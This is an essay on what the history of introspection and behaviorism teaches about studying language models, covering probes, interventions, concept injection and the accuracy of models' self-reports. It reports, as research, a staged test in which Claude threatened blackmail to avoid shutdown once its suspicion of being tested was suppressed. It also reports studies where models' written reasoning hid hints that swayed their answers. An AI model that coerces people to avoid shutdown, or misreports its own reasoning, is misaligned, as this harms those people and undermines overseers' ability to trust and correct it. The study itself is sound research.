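# The fall of behaviorism and the cognitive revolution: what they teach about studying the psychology of language models

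## What is model psychology, and why compare it with the history of psychology?

Model psychology is the empirical study of language models using psychological concepts such as belief, trait, memory or introspection. A language model is a computer program that continues text; chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on one. Researchers give models anxiety questionnaires and reasoning tests that psychologists wrote for children, and ask them how sure they are of an answer. When researchers have access to the numbers inside a model, they also read them and change them to see how the output changes.

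Psychologists who study humans have already argued at length about which kinds of evidence to trust. From about 1913, American psychologists began to give up trained introspection, in which observers reported on their own experience, and to study behavior instead. Behaviorism, the family of views behind that change, holds that psychology should explain behavior without appeal to inner mental causes. From the 1950s, many psychologists again explained behavior by inner causes, which they now described as internal representations and the processes that operate on them. Textbooks call this the cognitive revolution, though some historians doubt that it was a revolution.

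### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and have it predict each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable, repeating the process throughout the text. Developers don't program in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models develop their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are opaque even to the people who trained them.

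A pretrained model will continue any text in any voice, so it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of how an assistant should reply. They also use reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, human raters or another program score them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. These later stages change the model's internal processing as well as its replies. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes work in which the company's researchers showed versions of Claude from before and after these stages a message from a user who had unknowingly taken a dangerous dose of medication. Only the later version had internal patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous"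 while it was still reading the message.

To generate text, the model computes probabilities for the next word, picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two identical copies given the same input can therefore behave differently, as *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out.

A researcher can observe three things about such a system: its outputs, which are the text it produces; its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input and which change with every word; and its weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Anyone with an account can collect outputs, but only a model's developers can access its activations and weights unless they publish them. As a result, most work on internals uses small models and narrow tasks, as van Duijn, van der Meer and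 colleagues (2026) note in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The exceptions come largely from companies studying their own products, and outsiders have trouble replicating that work.

### Asking, testing and looking inside

The simplest way to learn about a model is to ask it, but its answer can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the columns and carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. One wrong account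 doesn't make every self-report worthless, but this one was fluent and sensible, and nothing in the conversation would have shown that it was wrong.

Testing means giving a model a task and scoring its response. In a well-known test of whether children understand that other people can be mistaken, Maxi leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard and goes out, and someone moves it to the green one while he is away. The child is then asked where Maxi will look. To answer "blue", the child has to distinguish what Maxi believes from what is true. Researchers can give any language model the same story and compare its score with children's scores. But the story and its answer may have appeared many times in the model's training text, so researchers vary it. If the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, and a model that still answers "blue" has probably matched a familiar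 pattern. Van Duijn and colleagues consider such variations helpful but the evidence still indirect, because more than one process can produce the right answer.

Researchers can ask a language model about itself or test its behavior. Both methods produce text, but researchers treat a model's answer about itself as a report that may be true, and score a test response as right or wrong whatever it seems to reveal about the model. The two methods can also give different results. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' answers about their own behavior with their measured behavior. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its answers predicted its behavior less accurately than other models' descriptions of themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the study's measure). Some of that gap may come from averaging the other models' answers, which reduces noise. But each model's answers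 also matched its own behavior barely better than they matched other models' behavior.

The newest method is to look inside the model. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to think silently of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, they used a technique that translates activations into the words a model is inclined to produce, and "Soccer" topped the list. Claude then answered soccer. This was only a correlation, since the pattern could have tracked the answer without affecting it. To test this, the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern and changed nothing else. Claude now answered that it had been thinking of rugby.

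### Probes and interventions

The rugby experiment had two steps, reading and then altering. A small invented example shows the general form of each.

Suppose that a network has only two activations at some layer (a layer is one stage of its processing; a real model has thousands of activations at each). Researchers feed it four film reviews and write down the numbers:

| Review | First activation | Second activation |
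|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Positive | 2 | 3 |
| Negative | −2 | 3 |
| Negative | −4 | 1 |

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a cutoff. Here, a probe can label all four reviews correctly by multiplying the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then labeling a review positive if the total exceeds zero.

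That success is very weak evidence so far. A straight line can separate four points under 14 of the 16 possible ways of labeling them positive or negative, so the probe would probably have succeeded with random labels too. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on reviews it has not seen. They also train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend this random-label control. They also recommend keeping probes simple, because a powerful enough probe can itself compute the property instead of finding it in the network.

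Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. The network may never use it. To find out, researchers need an intervention, meaning a change to the activations or weights followed by a look at the output. In the example, the positive reviews average (3, 2) and the negative ones (−3, 2). The difference between the averages is (6, 0), which gives a direction from negative to positive. Now take the first review, with activations (4, 1), and subtract that difference:

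(4, 1) − (6, 0) = (−2, 1)

The researchers let the network continue from the altered numbers and ask it whether the reviewer liked the film. If the answer flips from yes to no, the network was using that direction. If the answer stays the same, the network may still have been using it, because a second copy of the information elsewhere could have preserved the answer. Barez and colleagues warn that one change can disturb several things at once, so an intervention can show that an internal state influences behavior without showing how the whole mechanism works.

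The same logic works in a full-scale model. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but Anthropic reports that a pattern for "spider" appears partway through the processing. When researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6".

### The matching periods in psychology

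Each way of studying a model has a rough counterpart in the history of psychology.

| From | Main approach in psychology | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | Introspection: Wilhelm Wundt opens his laboratory in Leipzig; his student Edward Titchener later has trained observers in America break their experience into simple parts | Asking the model about itself |
| 1913 | Behaviorism: John B. Watson calls for a psychology of observable behavior; B. F. Skinner becomes its best-known later figure | Testing what the model does |
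| 1950s | Cognitive psychology: George Miller, Noam Chomsky, Herbert Simon and others explain memory, language and problem solving by internal processes | Explaining outputs by internal states |

The last row fits worst, because cognitive psychologists in the 1950s could not read a representation directly from a person's brain, let alone replace it with another. They inferred inner processes from behavior, such as how long people took to answer and what mistakes they made. A researcher can now replace a language model's representation of "spider" with one of "ant", but no psychologist in any of these periods could do the equivalent with human thought.

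Behaviorists had their own vocabulary, and much of it survives in machine learning. The standard illustration is a hungry rat in a box with a bar and a light. Pressing the bar releases a food pellet, but only while the light is on. After some time the rat presses often when the light is on and seldom when it is off. The light is the stimulus, the feature of the surroundings that comes to control the behavior. Pressing the bar is the response. Skinner counted any movement that pushed the bar down as the same response, whether the rat used either paw or its tail. The food is the reinforcement, a consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely. A strict behaviorist would say that this description doesn't need to mention what the rat wants or expects.

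Reinforcement learning has the same structure, with a prompt in place of the light, an answer in place of the bar press and a score in place of the food. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as more than a metaphor, because both approaches judge the learner by observable results and leave out its internal representations. That seems a fair description of the reward, but it applies less to the finished model. The model learned most of its language by predicting text before anyone scored its answers, and anyone with access can inspect its activations, however it was trained.

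### Two questions, and some reasons for caution

The study of language models may be repeating behaviorism. Much of it involves giving a system inputs and scoring the outputs, and critics of behaviorism argued that such evidence could not reveal what produced the behavior. If researchers can read and alter a model's internal states between input and output, they may be able to settle disputes that psychologists could only argue about. They may also collect many measurements and leave those disputes unresolved.

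The history is an imperfect guide to either question, partly because language models, unlike laboratory rats, learn from human descriptions of minds. A model has processed countless accounts of people remembering, doubting and examining their own feelings, and it can produce similar accounts whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concludes that conversation alone cannot separate real introspection from confabulation, a plausible account that the speaker has made up. He therefore planted a known concept in the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time when he planted it at the best layer and strength. The rate is low, but the method checks self-reports in a way that Titchener could not.

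Researchers can also copy a model and run it again from exactly the same starting point. Psychologists can't do this with people, because someone who has heard the story of Maxi can't hear it again for the first time. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found out that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but its activations contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional". Researchers at Anthropic suppressed these and other patterns connected with the suspicion of being tested, then ran the scenario again. This time the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Psychologists can't remove one suspicion from a person and repeat an experiment in this way. But because a model picks its words partly at random, comparing a single run before the change with a single run after it would prove little.

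The last difference, and the hardest to deal with, is that we don't know whether language models have an inner life. When Watson proposed to leave consciousness out of psychology, his readers did not doubt that they were conscious. They disagreed about whether a science could use that fact. Anthropic states that its experiments do not show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything at all. There is similar doubt about simpler abilities. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models need vastly more language than children do before they begin to pass tests like Maxi's, which suggests that equal scores need not mean similar processes. Behaviorists who refused to talk about beliefs were ignoring something that people plainly have, but researchers who refuse to talk about a language model's beliefs might be ignoring nothing, or they might be ignoring processes that psychology has not yet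 named.

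## Why did psychology abandon trained introspection, and should that make us distrust what models say about themselves?

Psychologists lost confidence in trained introspection largely because two groups of expert observers described the same kind of experience in incompatible ways, and the only way to check them was more introspection. But "introspection" covered several procedures, and the one that failed was the most ambitious. Whether its failure counts against a language model's self-reports depends on which procedure those reports resemble and whether researchers now have a check that psychologists lacked.

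### Short reports and long ones

Wilhelm Wundt distrusted the kind of introspection that textbooks attribute to him. He accepted an observer's report only if the experimenter controlled the stimulus, the observer answered at once and the result could be repeated. An observer might signal when a sensation appeared, or say whether a tone was higher than the one before it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* explains, his laboratory therefore produced mostly reaction times and discrimination thresholds, with few descriptions of inner experience. Wundt thought experiments could not be used to study thinking and memory, and proposed studying them through the products of human culture.

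Two of his students rejected that limit. Edward Titchener at Cornell and Oswald Külpe at Würzburg gave people tasks that required thought, then had them describe everything that had passed through their minds. These descriptions came from memory and could be long. Titchener believed training would make them reliable. The main fault he trained his observers to avoid was the "stimulus error", his term for describing an object instead of the experience of it. Someone looking at a rectangular table top will usually report a rectangle, but Titchener wanted them to describe the lopsided shape it projects onto the eye.

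### The dispute over imageless thought

Most psychologists in 1900 assumed that people think in images, a term that included remembered sounds and silent speech as well as mental pictures. In 1901 two of Külpe's students, Mayer and Orth, studied what happens between hearing a word and replying with another. They had only four observers, including themselves. When Mayer heard "metre", he replied "trochee", a metrical foot in poetry. He reported that something had happened in his mind between the two words that was neither a definite image nor an act of will, and that he could not describe it further.

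Researchers at Würzburg collected many more reports like this one. By 1907 Karl Bühler was giving observers, often Professor Külpe, a cryptic sentence to interpret and then asking what had gone on in their minds before they understood it. Most of what they described contained no images.

Titchener ran similar experiments at Cornell, with himself and his graduate students as observers. They reported no imageless thoughts, only fleeting images and slight bodily sensations, as his theory predicted. He concluded that the Würzburg observers were poorly trained and kept committing the stimulus error. They reported what their experiences were about and overlooked the faint muscular tensions that the experiences consisted of. Wundt objected to the method itself, because the observers were describing something that was already over, which left them open to suggestion. He called the studies "counterfeit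 experiments".

More sessions would not have settled the dispute, because both theories could explain any report. When a Würzburg observer found no image, Titchener could reply that the image had been too faint for that observer to notice. When a Cornell observer found muscle tension, a defender of imageless thought could reply that the tension accompanied the thought but was irrelevant to it. Neither reply could be tested, because the only evidence about an observer's accuracy was another report.

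James Rowland Angell, a Chicago psychologist who doubted that imageless thoughts existed, complained in *Imageless Thought* (1911) that the debate had come down to "It is!" or "It isn't!". He thought that either there were two kinds of human mind, which seemed to him about as likely as a race of people with six fingers on each hand, or some very competent observers were wrong about their own experience. He chose the second explanation, though he admitted that the number of people who disagreed with him was "suspiciously large" for it. He called for a more decisive experiment but had none to offer.

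The observers may have disagreed less than their professors did. According to a post on a philosophy blog, also titled *Imageless Thought* (2006), the psychologists Christy Monson and Russell Hurlburt argue that observers in both camps reported experiences one could fairly call imageless, but that one camp redescribed them, for instance as images too faint to describe. The blogger found their history neither scholarly nor theoretically deep. But if Monson and Hurlburt are right, the camps disagreed about how to interpret largely similar reports, and their dispute is weaker evidence against introspection than the usual story suggests.

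### Watson's argument

Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, used the stalemate to argue against introspection. He said that when a result can't be reproduced, physicists suspect the apparatus, while psychologists tell the colleague who failed to reproduce it that his introspection is untrained. He listed imageless thought among the speculative questions on which psychology was stuck, and predicted that unless psychologists gave up introspection, they would still be arguing in two hundred years about whether sounds have the quality of "extension". He proposed studying behavior instead, as part of a wider program for psychology.

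The complaint about blaming the observer is a good one, because researchers who dismiss every unwelcome report as incompetent can't discover that their theory is false. But that doesn't make every kind of self-report useless. Leahey, in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology* (1992), points out that introspection was never one agreed method. Wundt rejected both the ordinary self-observation that William James, the Harvard psychologist, relied on and the memories that Titchener and the Würzburg school used. Titchener himself called the term introspection "highly equivocal" in *The Schema of Introspection* (1912). Watson's objection is strong against a long description of a remembered thought, but weak against a judgment about which of two tones is higher, since the experimenter knows the answer.

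Psychologists did not stop asking people about their minds. In *'Introspectionism' and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, Costall (2006) argues that Watson largely invented the dominant school he claimed to be overthrowing, and that introspection never went away. Many German psychologists returned to something like Wundt's caution. According to the encyclopedia's supplement on *European Responses*, they often required observable behavior to support an observer's reports.

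### People are often wrong about why they did something

Cognitive psychologists later brought inner processes back into their explanations, but many still doubted that people could observe those processes. Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case for this doubt in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They changed something in a situation, measured whether people responded differently, and then asked them what had influenced their responses.

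In one study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which hinted at an answer to a later question. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of target answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

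When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. To test whether the students were really aware of the influence, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported it by the estimated number who had been influenced. If a word pair produced five extra "Tide" answers and ten students credited it, the ratio would be 200 percent. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244 percent. For some word pairs, no one reported an influence that was real, and for others, many more students reported an influence than were estimated to have been influenced.

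Another study asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason for their choice, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum. Fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied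 that the swinging cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what usually causes what. This fits a finding by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. People are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present, but participants who had just behaved this way insisted that the others had made no difference. Outsiders who heard the experiments described also thought the other witnesses would make no difference. The participants seem to have known no more about the causes of their behavior than strangers did.

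These studies don't show how often people are wrong in daily life. The experimenters chose situations in which they expected errors, although they admit that they were no better than their subjects at guessing which influences would matter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, when introspection should concern the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately remember comparing the fabric without knowing that the stockings' position had biased the comparison. That seems right, but when people ask each other or language models for explanations, they usually want to know the causes.

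Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, gave the most useful reply. They treated a verbal report as behavior to be explained, so a psychologist should first ask how a person produces it. Someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 can report the intermediate results because those results are already the focus of attention in short-term memory. Someone who is asked afterwards why one detergent came to mind has no such record and must infer an answer. On this account, thinking aloud can be good evidence even if all of Nisbett and Wilson's findings are correct.

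### Explanations and written reasoning in language models

The model that added 36 and 59 made a mistake similar to the detergent students'. Its explanation was that it had carried the 1, but it had reached the answer another way. Ericsson and Simon's distinction suggests that the explanation had to come from somewhere else, because neither of the two paths that Anthropic's researchers traced had produced any text for the model to read back. The tracing method has limits, but in this case the explanation clearly didn't match the computation.

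Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like thinking aloud. This text can affect the answer, because the model computes each new word partly from the words it has already written, but it can also omit something that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a design very close to that of the word-pair study. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

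Both models are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The experiment also used a hint that a model could follow without writing anything down. When a model can't solve a problem without intermediate steps, it has to do some of the calculation in writing, and the written steps are probably a better guide to how it reached the answer. Even then, the text may leave out something that affected the answer.

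### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

If a model has access to information about itself that other models lack, it should predict its own behavior better than another model can, even one trained on that behavior. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the first one's behavior. The first model still predicted itself better, and when the researchers changed its behavior by further training, its predictions changed too. This worked only for simple tasks, and a model that predicts its next answer may just be computing that answer internally and reporting a feature of it.

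*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) used a stricter comparison. A model that has learned English grammar assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here". Researchers can measure those probabilities directly and can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. The 21 open models tested often answered correctly, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a different model with nearly identical knowledge. The models therefore showed no special access to their own knowledge of grammar. *Strangers to Themselves* found much the same for models' descriptions of their general behavior.

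These results are compatible because Binder's models were trained to predict their own behavior and Song's were not. Neither study altered a particular internal state to see whether the model's report changed accordingly.

### Planting a thought

Titchener's own laboratory once came close to a check of this kind. In 1910 his student C. W. Perky asked people to look at a screen and imagine an object there, such as a banana. Without telling them, she projected a faint patch of color in the right shape, just bright enough to see. Except when someone mishandled the projector, nobody realized they were seeing anything real, not even the laboratory's trained introspectors. The patches still affected them, and some were surprised to find themselves imagining an upright banana after trying to imagine a horizontal one. A later psychologist, Sydney Segal, at first failed to reproduce the effect and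 succeeded only after getting her subjects to relax. However large the effect is, Perky could tell that her observers were mistaken because she knew what was on the screen. Nobody at Cornell or Würzburg had a similar way to check what people reported about their thoughts.

Lindsey gained the same advantage with a language model by planting concepts in it. To obtain a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, then added the pattern while it processed a question about whether it detected one. A second model graded the answers. The first model passed only if it answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that had already written "dust"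 could infer the injection from the odd word in its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 20 percent of trials with an injection and made no false claims in 100 trials without one, so its successes did not come from simply agreeing with the experimenter. Many of its failures are odd. For example, when the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

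The injection may merely disrupt the model and turn some of its "no" answers into "yes". The title of one critique, *Introspection or entropy?*, suggests a similar explanation, since entropy measures how unpredictable the output is. Lindsey tried to rule this out by planting the same patterns while the model answered unrelated questions to which it normally says no. "Yes" answers did not increase at the strength he used in the main test. He also considered that the model might claim to detect a pattern because doing so let it mention the concept. When he invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still passed 18 percent of 50 trials.

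The model's ability to detect an injection depended heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

Later studies give stronger evidence that models can detect a planted word than that they can name it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. They reject answers in which the model says it is having its "usual thoughts" about the planted word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the effect in openly available models and found that they often noticed something wrong but misnamed it, guessing common words such as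 "apple". "Apple" was also among the most common guesses from one of Lindsey's model variants when he had planted nothing. A model may therefore detect a real disturbance but give a stock answer about its content, much as the students knew they had said "Tide" but made up the reason.

### What should count as introspection

Researchers disagree about how directly a model's internal state must lead to its report for the report to count as introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan argue that a model isn't introspecting when it describes how it composed a piece of creative writing. They see a minimal case of introspection when a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, because the setting affects the text from which the model infers it.

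Lindsey's definition is narrower. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the state must not influence the report through the model's own output. The temperature case fails this last test because a person who read the same text could make the same inference. Lindsey also requires the model to register the state internally before reporting it, and acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this. His definition is better for deciding whether a model's self-reports can give researchers information they couldn't get by reading the rest of its output. Comsa and Shanahan's definition is often enough for judging whether a report is accurate.

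### How far the old failure applies

The imageless-thought dispute dragged on because neither side could establish what an observer's mind had contained. A researcher who plants a concept in a language model knows at least what was added, and can call a report wrong without appealing to anyone's training. Because of this difference, Watson's main argument against introspection doesn't carry over to such experiments.

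Titchener could only train people towards reports that he already considered correct, whereas researchers who inject a concept into a model know what it should report. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model, DeepSeek-7B, that learned to report briefly injected concepts. It then correctly named "volcano", which had not been injected during training, and this is evidence that it learned more than a list of answers. It may still have learned only to detect injections, which never occur in ordinary use. Lindsey makes the same reservation about his own results.

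In another respect, language models' reports about themselves are less reliable than those of Titchener's observers. His students had learned his theory, which probably influenced what they found, but they had been having thoughts for years before they met him. A language model learned even its words for inner states from human writing, and its developers then trained it in how to talk about itself.

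That training makes a model's denials as doubtful as its claims. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier part of a conversation with Qwen-32B, an open model, and asked about them afterwards. The model normally denied that anything had happened. But when the researchers translated its intermediate activations into the words those activations favored, they found clear signs that it had detected the concepts. These signs faded in the last layers before the output.

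Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false claims rose by only 0.6 percent. If the document had worked merely by suggestion, which Wundt warned about, the model would also have claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. They also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had planted. This rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, compared with about 3.17 for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts, so the model did better than chance but was still wrong much of the time.

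So the history gives good reason to distrust a model's unaided account of why it gave an answer, but much less reason to dismiss a short report about a state that the researcher has set. A single reply can mix claims that can be checked with claims that can't. When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations" into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought and named it correctly, and both claims could be checked. It also described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing, which could no more be checked than Mayer's report about the trochee.

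## What did behaviorists actually claim?

Behaviorists had different reasons for rejecting explanations by inner mental causes. Watson thought mental states were too private for science. Skinner accepted that thoughts and feelings exist but denied that they explain what people do. Several philosophers argued that statements about minds are statements about behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* treats these claims as logically separate, although Skinner accepted some version of each.

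### Three cases against inner causes

Methodological behaviorism, Watson's main position, is a rule about how to do psychology. Science needs evidence that more than one person can check, and only the person with a toothache can feel it. Psychologists should therefore study behavior, and not appeal to beliefs and desires or build theories of internal processing. Someone can follow this rule without denying that the toothache exists or defining the word "toothache".

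Skinner, who called his view radical behaviorism, counted thinking as behavior, like walking. He supposed that the same principles governed both, so that one thought could reinforce another. He objected only to using thoughts to explain actions. Suppose a man reaches for an object because he has classified it as a wallet. Skinner argued that classifying is also behavior, so a psychologist still has to explain it. He thought the explanation had to end outside the man, in his surroundings and history of reinforcement.

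Skinner had another argument, which doesn't depend on calling thought behavior. Suppose that going without water reliably makes an animal thirsty, and that thirst reliably makes it drink. A psychologist can then predict the drinking from the deprivation without mentioning thirst. In 1953 Skinner wrote that knowing about the middle link may throw light on the relationship between the outer two but "can in no way alter it".

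The logic is sound, but it helps only a psychologist who knows the history well enough to make the prediction. Critics also reply that a history affects people through how they represent their situation. Years of reward for eating ice cream make no difference to someone who doesn't recognize the ice cream in front of them. A language model's developers may have all of its training text and still find it easier to read an internal state than to predict the model's behavior from trillions of words.

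Logical behaviorism is a theory of meaning, and its best-known defenders were philosophers. Carl Hempel, a logical positivist, claimed that every meaningful psychological statement can be translated into one that mentions only physical behavior. Positivists held that the meaning of a scientific statement lies in the observations that would verify it. Gilbert Ryle compared mental states to brittleness. When we call a glass brittle, we say that it breaks easily, but we don't name an event inside it that makes it break. On this view, when we say that a woman believes it is raining, we are saying what she would do in various circumstances, such as take an umbrella if she went out.

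This conflicts with the common belief that feelings cause behavior. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who behaves jealously at the slightest provocation. Most people would say he does so because he feels jealous. But if his jealousy is just his tendency to behave that way, it can't also be the cause, since nothing causes itself.

### Defining a concept by its measurement

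Behaviorists still needed words such as "hunger" and "intelligence", and many of them took their way of defining such words from a book about physics. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that a concept means nothing more than the set of steps, or "operations", someone takes to apply it. His main example was length. A surveyor can lay a ruler along a field, but an astronomer has to calculate the distance to a star from angles. Bridgman concluded that "ruler length" and "triangular length" are different concepts unless someone shows that the two procedures agree where both can be used. He thought defining concepts this carefully would have prepared physicists for Einstein, who asked how anyone could establish that two distant events happened at the same time.

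Verhaegh (2020), in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, shows that Bridgman was more cautious than his followers. He recommended an attitude and warned that concepts are too hazy for a clean logical analysis, but psychologists turned the attitude into a doctrine, operationism. Skinner, then a graduate student, dropped "involuntary" and "unconscious" from the definition of a reflex and left only an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. In 1932 he put "operational definitions of all psychological concepts" on a list of his goals for the next thirty years. Edwin Boring, who clashed with Skinner over behaviorism, also used operationism, in his case to defend the scientific study of sensation. Verhaegh concludes from the Harvard archives that these psychologists mostly used operationism to justify views they already held and to attack opposing ones.

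In 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, Boring wrote the best-known slogan for this way of thinking, that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant it as a narrow starting definition that later research might widen. As a complete definition, it would make the tests infallible. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objects on this ground to defining intelligence as passing any particular test, because nobody could then ask whether a system that failed was intelligent anyway. Two tests that ranked the same people differently would also measure two different intelligences, and neither could be used to correct the other.

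Textbooks still tell psychology students to define their variables operationally. This usually just means saying exactly how they measured something, which is good advice whether or not the measurement captures everything the word means.

### Variables between stimulus and response

Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, two of the leading behaviorists of the 1930s and 1940s, don't fit neatly under any of the three headings. The stimulus alone is often not enough to predict the response. The same rat in the same box will press the bar when it is hungry and ignore it when it has just eaten. Hull and Tolman therefore added variables between the stimulus and the response, which Tolman called intervening variables.

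Hull wanted quantitative laws. In a simple version of his theory, an animal's tendency to respond equals its habit strength multiplied by its drive. Habit strength grows with the number of rewarded trials, and drive grows with the hours since the animal last ate. In a made-up example, a well-trained rat has a habit strength of 0.8 and a drive of 0.5, so its tendency to respond is 0.4. If its drive falls to 0, its tendency to respond is also 0, however well it has learned. Tolman was more willing to speak of what an animal expects, because of what he saw rats do in mazes.

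Skinner had called such conditions "third variables". In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 10*, he suggests that his own kind of research may have parted from what became cognitive psychology when Tolman chose the word "intervening". The word implies that the variable is inside the animal, between stimulus and response, which raises the question of what it is.

In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists were using the same terms in two ways without noticing. An intervening variable, in their sense, only summarizes observations. For example, a 50 percent chance of winning $10 has an expected value of $5, which is calculated from the odds and the prize and doesn't refer to anything inside the gambler. A hypothetical construct is an unobserved thing or process that is supposed to exist. A term for one has what MacCorquodale and Meehl called surplus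 meaning, because it implies more than the observations that suggested it.

If "drive" is a name for a function of hours without food, the term may prove useless, but nobody can discover that drive doesn't exist. If it names a state of the rat's nervous system, a physiologist might find no such state, or find that it has effects Hull never measured. Psychologists can slip from one meaning to the other. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* gives the example of "response strength", which researchers introduce to describe how readily an animal responds and then use to explain why it responds. As a description, the term has no obvious advantage over "rate" or "probability".

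### Pain that never shows

The standard philosophical objections were to logical behaviorism, which makes the strongest claim. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that no mental state leads to a particular behavior on its own. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one you offer only if she knows it is ice cream and doesn't mind owing you a favor. To translate "she wants ice cream" into behavior, a philosopher has to mention what she knows and what else she wants, which are also mental states.

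Hilary Putnam went further and imagined super-Spartans, people who feel pain but never show it. In the most extreme version, they don't even have a tendency to wince or complain. If such people are conceivable, being in pain can't consist in a tendency to behave in a certain way. Conversely, perfect actors could have every tendency that goes with pain and feel nothing. A logical behaviorist might answer that super-Spartans would cry out if they stopped valuing self-control, but this brings in another mental state, as Chisholm and Geach said it must.

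Super-Spartans, who feel pain but show no outward sign of it, don't refute Watson or Skinner. Watson could say that science can't study such pain, and Skinner never denied that private pains exist.

### A machine that looks up its answers

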